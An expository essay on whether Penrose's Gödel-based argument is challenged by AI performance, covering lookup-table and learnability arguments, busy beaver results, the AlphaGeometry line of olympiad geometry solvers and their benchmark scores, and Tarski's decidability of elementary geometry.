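Even if Penrose is right that mathematicians do something no algorithm can do, a computer might still give the same answers. In 1990 Penrose noted that Deep Thought, then the leading chess computer, had beaten grandmasters, and that it relied on extensive calculation where people rely more on intuitive judgement. Its moves were good enough to win, although it produced them by a different process.

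In its strongest form, Penrose's claim is that no algorithm gives the same answers as human mathematicians to all of the infinitely many questions they could in principle settle. The response is that, even if this is true, an algorithm could still match people on every question anyone will ever ask it, because there are only finitely many of those.

### A table of prepared answers

Maudlin made this response in 1995 with a computer that does no thinking. Penrose could not understand a sentence that took 100 millennia to pronounce, so there are only finitely many questions an interrogator could ask him. Follow-up questions make no difference, because the whole conversation so far can count as one long question. A table therefore exists that pairs every possible conversation with the reply Penrose would give. A computer that looked up its replies in this table could match him for a thousand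 years, or a hundred million, without simulating his brain. Maudlin concludes that Gödel's theorem cannot show that a mathematician's outward behaviour is beyond every computer. He makes the same point about a single answer with a super-mathematician who checks all the whole numbers one by one, an infinite process whose output is the word "yes".

Penrose replied that this reasoning would rule out every inference from observation to physical theory. Astronomers' records of the planets are also finite, so a table could hold them, and they would fit a theory of chariots in the sky. He also thought it unreasonable to allow the computer exponentially more storage than the person. If questions can be 100 characters long and use 30 different symbols, the table needs about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Somebody also has to fill in the table, and a programmer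 who enters the correct answers to hard mathematical questions must already have the understanding that Penrose believes is non-algorithmic.

These are good reasons to think that the table explains nothing, but they don't show that no such table exists. Maudlin himself says that nobody could build it and that the computer would understand nothing. He and Penrose disagree about how much to idealise. No finite table could hold all the answers of a mathematician who lived for ever and answered infinitely many questions. Maudlin replies that Penrose could not answer infinitely many questions either, so it is unfair to demand this of a computer.

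### Tables, rules and learners

The claim that an algorithm could match a mathematician's output may mean only that a finite table of the answers exists. It may also mean that a program far smaller than the table gives the same answers, or that a learning algorithm could find such a program from a feasible number of examples. Only the last would explain how an AI system answers new questions correctly, since the table would be too large to store and nobody wrote the program by hand.

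A table can exist without a compact rule that generates it. A program can print the results of a million coin tosses, but it will almost certainly be about as long as the list of results. There are 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible lists and far fewer short programs, so fewer than one list in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list.

A rule can also be compact and still be impossible to learn from examples. A modern cipher, written as a program of about a page, can turn a short secret key into an endless stream of digits. If the cipher is secure, someone who has seen billions of the digits but not the key can do no better than guess the next one.

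Maudlin's argument shows only that the table exists. A language model is far too small to contain a table of all possible conversations, so when it solves problems that were not in its training data, it must be using something like a rule. This is evidence that part of human mathematics has a compact rule and that training can find it. It leaves open whether the same is true of everything mathematicians could ever establish.

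### One number for 17 trillion machines

The halting problem shows how far a rule can go on a problem that no algorithm solves in general. One example is the set of Turing machines with five states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape containing only 0s. Each machine has ten instructions, one for each pairing of a state with a symbol. An instruction either halts the machine or specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter. Each instruction therefore has 21 possibilities, which gives 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, machines.

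In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that no five-state machine that eventually stops runs for longer, and verified the proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. So anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine stops by running it for 47,176,870 steps, instead of looking it up in a table with 17 trillion entries. This takes an ordinary computer about a second, and if the machine is still running at the end, it will never stop.

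Finding the number was much harder than using it. Members of the collaboration wrote programs to recognise machines that run forever in various kinds of pattern, and wrote separate proofs for a few machines that none of the programs could settle. Penrose's point about the programmer applies here, since people had to understand why those machines never stop. But the finished proof is a string of symbols in a formal system, so a program that listed all possible proofs would eventually have reached it.

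A learner trained only on examples would probably get the number wrong. Machines that run for millions of steps and then stop are so rare that a random sample of a million machines would almost certainly contain none. A learner that took its limit from the longest run in the sample would therefore set it far too low. It would be right about nearly every machine but wrong about the rare ones that run past its limit and then stop, which are the ones that make the problem hard.

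The number also doesn't help with six states. In 2024 the collaboration found a six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, that starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down. It stops only if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one, and no method known at the time could determine whether that happens. Each number of states has its own limit, but no algorithm can compute the limit for every number of states, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Stefan O'Rear has described a machine with 748 states that stops only if set theory is contradictory. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove the value of the limit for 748 states. Such a proof, together with a run of O'Rear's machine up to the limit, would prove in set theory that set theory is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

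Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov showed in 2006 that an algorithm can decide halting for almost all programs of one kind. Their machines have a tape with a left-hand end, and a machine that runs off the end can do nothing more. A machine with very many states and random instructions will usually enter a new state at each of its early steps. While it does so, it is equally likely to move left or right at each step, so it will probably run off the end eventually. The algorithm runs the machine until it halts, runs off the end or repeats a state, and gives an answer in the first two cases. The proportion of machines for which it gives an answer approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

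The method depends on the tape having an end, and it fails on almost every program written for a purpose. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture keeps returning to the same states, so the algorithm stops without an answer almost at once. The algorithm's average performance on random programs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on programs that express mathematical questions. The same problem affects any test of Penrose's claim that reports only a percentage of correct answers, because his argument concerns particular computations, such as C_k(k), that could be extremely rare.

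### Right in the end

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard of success, which allows a method to change its answer any number of times, provided that it eventually settles on the right one. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) explains that nobody need know in advance when the method will settle, or be certain that it has. The self-correcting program that first answers "never" to every question about halting meets this standard.

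Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, use the same idea to fill in a table. For any whole number n, their learner starts with a table of 0s, with one entry for each of the first n programs on each of n inputs. It runs all these computations for one step, then two, then three, and so on, and changes an entry to 1 when its computation stops. After a finite time every entry is correct. But no algorithm can produce the finished table for every n and then stop, because it would solve the halting problem. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that learning is fundamentally different from computation.

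That conclusion is too strong, because their learner is an ordinary program. It differs from a program that solves the halting problem only in that it never signals that it has finished. When a commentator suggested in 1990 that mathematicians might work this way, Penrose replied that such a device would have to indicate when others could examine its output, which would amount to stopping. His reply holds for anyone who needs an answer by a certain date, but a machine that corrects itself can still approach results that no machine can produce with a guarantee.

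Gold also studied learners that have to find a rule, in a set-up described in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025). The learner receives the inputs and outputs of an unknown function, one pair at a time, and guesses a program for the function after each pair. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program for good. Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can do this for every function that is computable on all inputs.

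For any such learner, we can construct a computable function that it fails to learn. We start with any finite list of initial values. Continuing the list with 0s forever gives one computable function, and continuing it with 1s forever gives another. No single program is correct for both, so the learner must eventually change its guess on at least one of them. We run the learner on both until it does, keep the values that made it change, and repeat from there. The resulting function is computable, but the learner never stops changing its guess about it.

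Papazov and Flammarion show that learning becomes possible if the learner has more information. For example, it can learn every function that some program computes within a fixed limit on running time, or every computable function if each example comes with a rough upper bound on how many steps the computation took. But it may need an enormous number of examples. Even for functions that a machine can compute very quickly, and even when the learner is shown the machine's visible working, there is no general guarantee that a modest number of examples will be enough. These are worst-case results, and practical learners do better when the rules they encounter are of a kind they are suited to find.

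All of this assumes that a correct program exists. Papazov and Flammarion assume that a Turing machine can compute everything the human brain computes, which Penrose denies. If he is right about what mathematicians produce, no program agrees with them on every question, so any program a learner settles on will be wrong on at least one question. The learner might still be right about every question anyone asks in the next thousand years.

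### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) conjectured that classical learning algorithms, which run on ordinary rather than quantum computers, can efficiently find and model every pattern that occurs in nature. He has in mind the method AlphaFold uses, in which a large amount of computing in advance produces a good model that then guides the search through possible solutions.

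Hassabis (2026) argues in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* that cells, mountains and the orbits of planets have stable structures that developed and survived over time, which suggests that they contain some pattern a neural network could learn. He adds that a classical system might in the limit be able to simulate or learn most natural systems.

The conjecture conflicts with Penrose's position, because he regards minds as part of nature. If it covers what mathematicians write, then a computer can learn to reproduce their writing, contrary to his claim about performance. If a computer could also simulate the brain, his claim about physics would be false too. His claim about understanding might be true even if the other two are false.

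AlphaFold supports the conjecture in one difficult case, and the argument from survival gives some reason to expect others. That argument is much weaker for mathematics. Natural selection shaped the human brain but not the facts about which programs stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine all of those facts. The conjecture also needs a definition of nature. A computer running a cipher is a physical object, but if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can find the pattern in its digits. Hassabis could reply that nature does not produce ciphers, but he would then have to say whether it produces mathematical proofs.

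### Teachers and surroundings

Several commentators on *The Emperor's New Mind* complained that Penrose had neglected learning. Penrose answered in 1990 that learning introduces nothing new in principle, because a learning system's designers program its learning procedure at the start. He is right, so a learning system that matched human mathematicians in everything would be an algorithm that matched them.

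Penrose considered two ways something non-algorithmic might enter a learning system. A person might modify the system while it was learning, but he called that "clearly cheating". The system's environment might also supply something non-algorithmic. The psychologists Gilden and Lappin had suggested in their commentary that if the mind is not algorithmic, this may be because the world it lives in is not. Penrose replied that an environment is like the tape of a Turing machine, which the machine reads as it goes along, and that Turing had introduced the tape for that purpose.

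A Turing machine could solve the halting problem by looking up the answers on its tape, but the tape would have to be infinite to hold them all. Any finite input can be built into the program itself, and the result is still an algorithm. A language model learns from a finite collection of text, so the trained model is an algorithm even if the people who wrote the text were not.

Even so, the training text may matter to the dispute. If Penrose is right, the text contains the results of non-algorithmic understanding, and he can say of the model, as he said of Maudlin's table, that it borrowed its answers from people who understood them. This is plausible when the text contains the answer or something close to it, but less so when the model proves something nobody had proved before. Some geometry programs are trained on artificial examples instead of human proofs, but people still designed the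 source of those examples.

Penrose had already described how a machine might get further than its teachers. Once people see how to turn the implications of an insight into rules, he wrote, a robot can follow the rules faster and more accurately than they can, but "the very insight itself has not been automated". This explanation fits calculators and chess programs well, but it could also be applied to any other success, because one can always say that a machine that proves a new theorem is working out the implications of somebody else's insight. To make the idea testable, Penrose would have to name a kind of theorem that a machine working this way could not prove.

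### What would count as a test?

If an algorithm can give the same correct answers as a non-algorithmic process, then no number of correct answers from AI can show that human understanding is algorithmic. Critics who say a machine could copy the output without the process therefore protect Penrose's claim from AI results, whatever they intend. But his claim would then make no prediction that a machine's performance could contradict.

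Glymour and Kelly (1990), in *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*, argued that no observation of his behaviour could ever settle whether he is one. They first argued that mathematicians would all share the feeling of certainty on which Penrose relies if they shared an algorithm that produced it, so their agreement is no evidence either way. They then imagined a scientist who records Penrose's answers one by one and, after each, guesses whether he is algorithmic. The scientist only has to guess correctly from some point on, without ever being certain.

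No scientist can succeed at this for every possible sequence of answers, for much the same reason that Gold's learner fails. Suppose the answers follow a simple program until the scientist guesses "algorithmic", as a successful scientist eventually must. They then follow a sequence that no program can produce until the scientist guesses "not algorithmic", and then return to a simple program. If this repeats, the scientist never stops changing the guess. The argument works even if the scientist's own reasoning is non-algorithmic. Glymour and Kelly concluded that whether Penrose is a computer is a metaphysical question in Kant's sense.

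Penrose conceded that Glymour and Kelly were technically right. Even an oracle that can solve the halting problem, he explained, could never rule out that a machine which answers some questions correctly and never answers others is just a very slow oracle. But he called this an "absurdly narrow view" of science, because every physical theory has infinitely many rivals that fit the same finite data, and physicists still make progress by using judgement. This is a fair reply, because Glymour and Kelly's proof allows any sequence of answers, including ones nobody would take seriously. Scientists need a definite theory to judge, though, and Penrose has not yet supplied one.

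Kelly and Schulte proved that a theory that makes definite predictions can be testable even if no computer can work them out. Imagine a theory which predicts that some device will print a verdict, "true" or "false", on every statement of arithmetic, and that every verdict will be correct. Whenever the device declares that a number with a certain property exists, it also prints the smallest such number. No algorithm can produce all these verdicts. But if any verdict is wrong, a computer that keeps checking them will eventually find a wrong sum or two verdicts that contradict each other, such as "no number has this property" and "7 has this property". So the computer will eventually reject the theory if and only if it is false.

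Penrose's view lacks a test because it is indefinite, not because it is about something non-computable. He says no algorithm matches human mathematicians, but he does not specify a non-computable function that they do match. His prediction that long questioning would expose a machine helps a little, because luck is easy to rule out. The chance of guessing 1,000 yes-or-no answers correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A machine that kept answering hard new questions correctly would count against the prediction, and would count more the harder the questions were and the less human help it had. It could not refute the prediction outright, because the prediction sets no limit on how long the questioning might take.

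If Penrose gave up the prediction and claimed only that the process is different, he would lose both a test of his claim and his argument from Gödel's theorem to non-computable physics in the brain. Maudlin points out that physics deals with the motion of bodies, and that Gödel's theorem seems relevant only to the motions by which mathematicians speak or write their answers. If a computer could reproduce all of those motions, the theorem would give no reason to think that the physics of the brain is non-computable. A brain might still have non-computable physics, as Maudlin's super-mathematician does, but Penrose would need another argument for it.

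## How do programs solve olympiad geometry problems?

Penrose expects hard questioning to expose a machine sooner or later, and school competitions supply hard questions every year. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in which pupils under 20 work on six problems over two days. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Of the 150 problems set from 2000 to 2024, 45 were geometry. Geometry problems are especially relevant to the dispute because their proofs often depend on looking at a figure in a new way, as when Penrose's hexagons are seen as cubes.

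A geometry problem describes a figure in words, and the task is to prove that some relation always holds in it. The second problem of the 2010 olympiad, for example, starts with a triangle, the circle through its corners, and the centre of the circle that touches its three sides. It then adds four more points, and the task is to prove that two particular lines cross on the outer circle, whatever the shape of the triangle.

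### The missing point

Much of an olympiad geometry proof is routine deduction, such as using equal angles to show that triangles are similar, then using similarity to show that ratios are equal. The step that people call insight is usually an auxiliary construction, which adds a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention and that makes the proof possible. One could add infinitely many things to a figure, and nearly all of them are useless.

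A small example is the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Let ABC be a triangle with AB = AC. This equality is the only given fact, and it is not obvious how to use it. Add D, the midpoint of BC, and draw the line AD. The triangles ABD and ACD have AB = AC, BD = CD, and the side AD in common. All three sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. Once D is in the figure, the rest of the proof is routine.

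Another proof, usually credited to Pappus of Alexandria, avoids D by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. AB = AC, AC = AB, and the angle at A is shared, so triangle ABC is congruent to triangle ACB. This works only if the rules allow treating one triangle as two. So how much insight a theorem requires, from a person or a program, depends partly on which rules are available.

### The parts of AlphaGeometry

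*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) described AlphaGeometry, a program from Google DeepMind and New York University. A person first translates the problem into a small formal language of points and relations. In this language, the goal in the isosceles example becomes "eqangle b a b c c b c a", which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*).

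The program's deduction engine has a fixed list of rules of the form "if these relations hold, so does this one". It applies them to every combination of points, adds the results to its known facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The engine cannot add a point to the figure.

A second component does the algebra. It assigns each line a direction, so that the angle between two lines is the difference of their directions, and every equality of angles has the form a − b = c − d. Equal ratios of lengths take the same form once the lengths are replaced by their logarithms. The component then solves all these equations together by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations, and extracts any new equalities. For example, a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d together give b = d, since 2b and 2d both equal a + c.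 The two components run alternately, each using the other's results, until neither produces anything new.

If the engine has still not proved the goal, a language model proposes a construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine runs again with the new point, and this repeats until the proof is complete or the program reaches its limit. In the isosceles example, the engine cannot prove the goal alone, so the model proposes the midpoint of BC, and the engine finishes the proof in two steps. For the third problem of 2015, the program added three points and wrote a proof of 109 steps.

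The model is a neural network with 151 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than chatbots typically have, and it works only in the geometry language. In each of up to 16 rounds, the program keeps the 512 sequences of constructions that the model rates most probable, generates 32 continuations of each, and tries them all on the engine.

### Training examples from random diagrams

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data. Their program builds a random diagram by chaining together constructions from a fixed list, and the deduction engine derives everything it can from the diagram. For each deduced fact, the program then traces the deductions backwards to find the smallest set of assumptions that the proof needs.

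Some of those assumptions concern points that the fact does not involve. Suppose that a random diagram contains a triangle ABC, the altitudes from B and C, the points D and E where those altitudes meet the opposite sides, and the point H where the altitudes cross. The engine deduces that HA is perpendicular to BC, by a proof that uses D and E. The theorem can be stated without D and E, because H is the crossing point of the lines through B and C perpendicular to the opposite sides. The program therefore removes D and E from the problem and writes them into the proof as auxiliary constructions. A program can mechanically recognise that a finished proof used such a point, although choosing a useful one in advance is hard.

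Trinh and Luong (2024) report in *AlphaGeometry*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that the team started from one billion random diagrams. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which involved an auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps. None of the problems in the main test was among the theorems, although the program had rediscovered some well-known theorems by chance.

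The model trained first on all 100 million examples, then on the 9 million with constructions. Without the first stage, the finished program solved four fewer test problems. So training the model to predict the engine's deductions made it better at choosing points, presumably because a good point is one that this engine can use. The training used no human proofs, but people wrote the engine's rules and the list of constructions.

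### Twenty-five problems out of thirty

The test consisted of 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022, all of which could be expressed in the program's language. AlphaGeometry solved 25 within the contest's time limits. On the same problems, an average gold medallist scored 25.9, a silver medallist 22.9 and a bronze medallist 19.3. The human scores are estimates that count marks as fractions of a problem, so 4 points out of 7 count as 0.57. Contestants had to understand the problems in ordinary language, which the program did not have to do.

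Evan Chen, a mathematics coach and former gold medallist, examined some of the solutions for DeepMind and said they use angles and similar triangles "just as students do". The program's backward trace for the first problem of 2004 also showed that the translated theorem holds even if a point described as the midpoint of a side is not the midpoint. The original problem also requires a certain point to lie between two others, which the more general version does not guarantee.

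One of the 25 proofs is wrong. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that the ninth step of the proof for the first problem of 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line, which the earlier steps don't establish. They therefore count 24. Trinh and Luong had written that a computer verified every solution, so the error must have got past that check.

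*Newclid* (2024), which describes a rebuilt version of the program, reports that the language model could not find the points it needed for the second problem of 2019. When people supplied three of them, the original engine wrote the proof, so the engine already had all the rules it needed and the model was the weak part.

### How much did the neural network add?

AlphaGeometry's engine and algebra solved 14 of the 30 problems without the language model, and the model's suggestions added 11 more. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general language model, solved none when it had to write whole proofs. When it suggested points to the same engine, the total rose only to 15. Using hand-written rules to add points instead brought the total to 18. Trinh and colleagues could reasonably conclude that their model had learned something that general models and hand-written rules lacked, although later work weakened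 the part about hand-written rules.

The first challenge came from a method that adds no points. In the 1970s the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün showed how to turn a geometry problem into algebra. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, we can place B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes c(c − 2x) = 0, and the claim that the angles are equal becomes y(c − 2x) = 0. Multiplying the claim by c gives the same expression as multiplying the assumption by y. So if the assumption holds and B and C are different points (c ≠ 0), the claim holds too. Wu's method looks for identities of this kind systematically. In principle it can decide every problem in the test, but the polynomials may grow too large for the computer's memory, and reading them teaches little geometry.

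Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving 10 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again with different software on an ordinary laptop. It solved 15, all but one within five seconds, though four problems could not be entered into the software. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, together solved 21. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry had not, so the two together solved 27, more than the average gold medallist.

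At the end of 2025, Duan and colleagues reported results with a faster engine, which solved 15 of the 30 problems by itself. When they let it add points at random, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 25. They then replaced most of the randomness with a few fixed heuristics in a program called HAGeo. It measures an accurate drawing of the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that cross at one point or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. It adds some of these points, runs the engine and, if that fails, tries others. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems without a neural network, and it solved the geometry problems of the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds each.

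This does not mean that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance, since the engines differ. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times faster and, unlike AlphaGeometry's, can handle two names for the same point. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when its search was cut to 8 sequences per round, or at most about 4,000 constructions per problem. But a fast engine and a few thousand guesses were evidently enough for most of these problems, so a high score on them is weak evidence of anything like insight in the choice of points.

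The methods differ more on harder problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.47, against 2.85 for the original 30. AlphaGeometry, running with a reduced search, solved 177 of them. Adding random points solved 204 with 2,048 attempts per problem, and HAGeo solved 263, or 287 with four times as many attempts. Of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher, however, AlphaGeometry solved only 2 and HAGeo at most 9. Guessing works much less well when a proof needs several unusual points at once.

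### AlphaGeometry2 and its rivals

The 30 problems in the original test also left out many IMO geometry problems. AlphaGeometry's language could express only 66 per cent of those set from 2000 to 2024. It could not express problems about moving points or problems that ask for the size of an angle. When DeepMind's team translated all 45 problems from those years into 50 formal ones, splitting some into parts, AlphaGeometry solved 27, or 54 per cent. An average bronze medallist scores 27.1 on that set.

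Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42 of the 50 problems (84 per cent), against 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Chervonyi and colleagues changed nearly every part of the system. The new formal language can express 88 per cent of the problems, and the deduction engine is more than 300 times faster. The language model is based on Google's Gemini and trained on about 300 million artificial theorems, half of which need added points. Several searches run in parallel with different settings, and each shares any fact it proves about the original figure with the others.

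The engine also accepts points that may turn out to be identical, which permits a trick that olympiad contestants know well. To prove that the crossing point of lines a and b lies on a circle, it may be easier to start from the point where a meets the circle and prove that this point lies on b. The language model has to propose this second point. The engine then proves that it lies on b, so the two points are the same and the original claim follows.

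Even with its better model, AlphaGeometry2 still needed search. Of the problems it solved, 26 required added points. Using only the model's most probable suggestion, with no search, solved 2 of these, and sampling 32 suggestions solved 9. The model narrows an infinite choice of constructions, but its first suggestion is rarely the right one.

Six of the eight remaining problems could not be expressed in the language because they involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points. The other two can be solved with techniques such as inversion, which turns a figure inside out through a circle. The engine had no rules for these techniques, and without them it would need longer proofs and more added points. The mirror-image proof of the isosceles theorem likewise uses a stronger rule in place of a construction.

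Other groups soon did slightly better on the 50 problems. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes Seed-Geometry, which trained on 230 million generated problems and solved 43. Seed-Geometry also solved the geometry problem of IMO 2025 in two seconds, once people had translated it. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, trained a general language model to work with an engine over as many as 200 exchanges per problem. Their system, InternGeometry, proposes intermediate statements as well as points, and checks whether the engine can prove each statement before it tries the next. After training on only about 13,000 examples, it solved 44, including the two that had needed techniques missing from AlphaGeometry2. It did much worse when it could add points but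 not propose intermediate statements.

*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes TongGeometry, which also invents problems. It solved all 30 problems in the original set, and according to Zhang and colleagues' preprint, none took more than 38 minutes on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. The organisers of a 2024 competition in Beijing used one of its problems in the test.

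Now that programs have solved every problem in the original set, some work in 2026 has aimed to use less specialised training. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports solving 22 of the 30 after training on 100,000 artificial problems, a thousandth as many as AlphaGeometry used. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State*, combined an engine of fewer than 200 rules with an unmodified version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solved 21.

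| Solver | Source of the added points | Of the 30 problems | Of the 50 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 | 14 |
| Wu's method | None | 15 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-written rules | Fixed rules | 18 | – |
| *Average bronze medallist* | | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | None | 21 | – |
| Omni-Geo (Xu and colleagues) | General language model | 21 | – |
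| Euclid-Omni | Language model, 100,000 examples | 22 | – |
| *Average silver medallist* | | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model, 100 million examples | 25 (one proof flawed) | 27 |
| Random points with a faster engine | Chance | 25 | – |
| *Average gold medallist* | | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry | As AlphaGeometry | 27 | – |
| HAGeo | Fixed heuristics and chance | 28 | – |
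| TongGeometry | Neural networks | 30 | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models, 300 million examples | 30 | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | Language model, 230 million examples | – | 43 |
| InternGeometry | General language model, 13,000 examples | – | 44 |

The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) rates both AlphaGeometry2 and HAGeo at the level of a gold medallist, but HAGeo's rating is based on the easier set of 30 problems and AlphaGeometry2's on all 50.

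### General language models

All these programs need a separate engine to carry out the deductions, and most need a person to translate the problem. Until 2025, language models seemed unable to solve these problems without such help. Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model scored 0 on both sets of problems, the same as GPT-4 a year earlier.

At IMO 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each reached the gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that both received full credit on five problems. They missed only the sixth, as did the system in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), which was built from general language models. All three therefore solved that year's geometry problem, which was the second.

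In July 2026 an AI model from the Chinese company RedNote, also called Xiaohongshu, achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 points out of 42 a year before (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. RedNote said that its rules for the test forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same six problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for all four, though his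 private test carries less weight than the official grading.

Full marks mean that every geometry problem was solved, but one contest contains very few of them, so these results are weaker evidence about geometry in particular than a score on 50 problems would be. However, the problems were new, whereas a model tested on the olympiads of 2000 to 2024 may have been trained on published solutions. This was one reason Trinh and colleagues distrusted any success GPT-4 might have had.

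General models have done less well at suggesting points for a separate deduction engine. *Euclid-Omni* found that prompting commercial models for constructions brought only modest gains, mostly on problems that need at most one added point. This may be partly because a point that would help a human contestant, who can use inversion or coordinates, is useless to an engine without rules for those techniques. A model that writes the whole proof can choose its techniques and constructions together, but it has no list of rules that someone could read to learn which deductions it can make.

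## Does success at olympiad geometry count against Penrose?

Long before Penrose wrote about minds, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can, in principle, decide every statement of elementary geometry. That covers nearly every geometry problem an olympiad could set. Makowsky (2013), in *The Decidability of Elementary Geometry*, dates the theorem to 1931 and 1951. The theorem largely determines what a program's success in geometry can show about Penrose's argument.

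### A complete geometry

Tarski's *What Is Elementary Geometry?* (1959) sets out a formal system whose variables stand only for points. Its two basic relations are that one point lies between two others and that two points are as far apart as two others. Lines, triangles and circles need no variables of their own, because a few points determine each of them. The system has twelve single axioms, plus an infinite family of axioms that share one pattern and together express that a line has no gaps.

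Tarski proved that this system is complete and decidable. For any statement in its language, the axioms prove either the statement or its negation, and an algorithm can determine which. Completeness alone provides a crude algorithm, which lists all the proofs until it reaches a proof of the statement or of its negation.

A better method uses coordinates. Each point becomes a pair of numbers, and each statement becomes a claim about polynomial equations and inequalities. The method then removes the variables one at a time. For example, a line at distance d from the centre of a circle of radius r meets the circle if some number x satisfies x² + d² = r². This is equivalent to d² ≤ r², which doesn't contain x. Once all the variables are gone, only comparisons between particular numbers remain, and a computer can check those.

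### Why Gödel's theorem does not apply

Gödel's theorem applies only to systems in which one can make statements about all whole numbers, and the language of elementary geometry cannot express "for every whole number". Geometry does allow some arithmetic, since one can mark off 2, 3 or 17 units on a line, given a unit length, and multiply any two lengths using similar triangles.

Removing the other variables reduces any condition on a single number x to polynomial equations and inequalities in x. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros, so the numbers that meet the condition form finitely many separate points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no condition in this language is met by all of them and nothing else.

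Penrose's argument therefore doesn't apply to elementary geometry. No program can translate every statement of the form "this program never halts" into an equivalent statement of elementary geometry, because Tarski's algorithm would then solve the halting problem. Elementary geometry can't state its own Gödel sentence either, because the consistency of its axioms is a claim about every possible proof, and so about every whole number, which elementary geometry can't express.

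Tarski also considered a slightly richer theory, however, which adds variables for finite sets of points and can describe polygons with any number of corners. In that theory, a number n on the line is a whole number if some finite set contains n and, for each of its members except 0, the point one unit to the left. If n is 2.5, the steps to the left never land on 0, so the set would have to be infinite. The richer theory contains Peano arithmetic, and Tarski proved that no algorithm decides it.

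### Slow algorithms and missing problems

The general procedure can be impractically slow. MathWorld cites *Real Quantifier Elimination Is Doubly Exponential* (Davenport and Heintz, 1988). In the worst case, the computation needed to remove n variables grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion when n is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10. Olympiad theorems are usually easier than the worst case, because they only say that something holds for every figure of a certain kind. *Complexity of deciding Tarski algebra* (Grigoriev, 1988) describes a faster method for statements like these, which rarely switch between "for every" and "there is".

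General-purpose logic programs also struggled with Tarski's axioms. *Automated Theorem Proving and Its Prospects* (Fearnley-Sander, 1996) reviews a book by Art Quaife, who gave the axioms to a theorem prover called OTTER. The hardest geometry theorem OTTER proved was that the diagonals of a rectangle bisect each other. This took 555 seconds and relied on 23 results it had proved earlier. With coordinates, the proof takes one line: if B − A = C − D, then A + C = B + D, so the diagonals have the same midpoint.

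The olympiad programs are faster than Tarski's procedure but lack its guarantee of an answer. When AlphaGeometry finds no proof, the statement may be either true or false.

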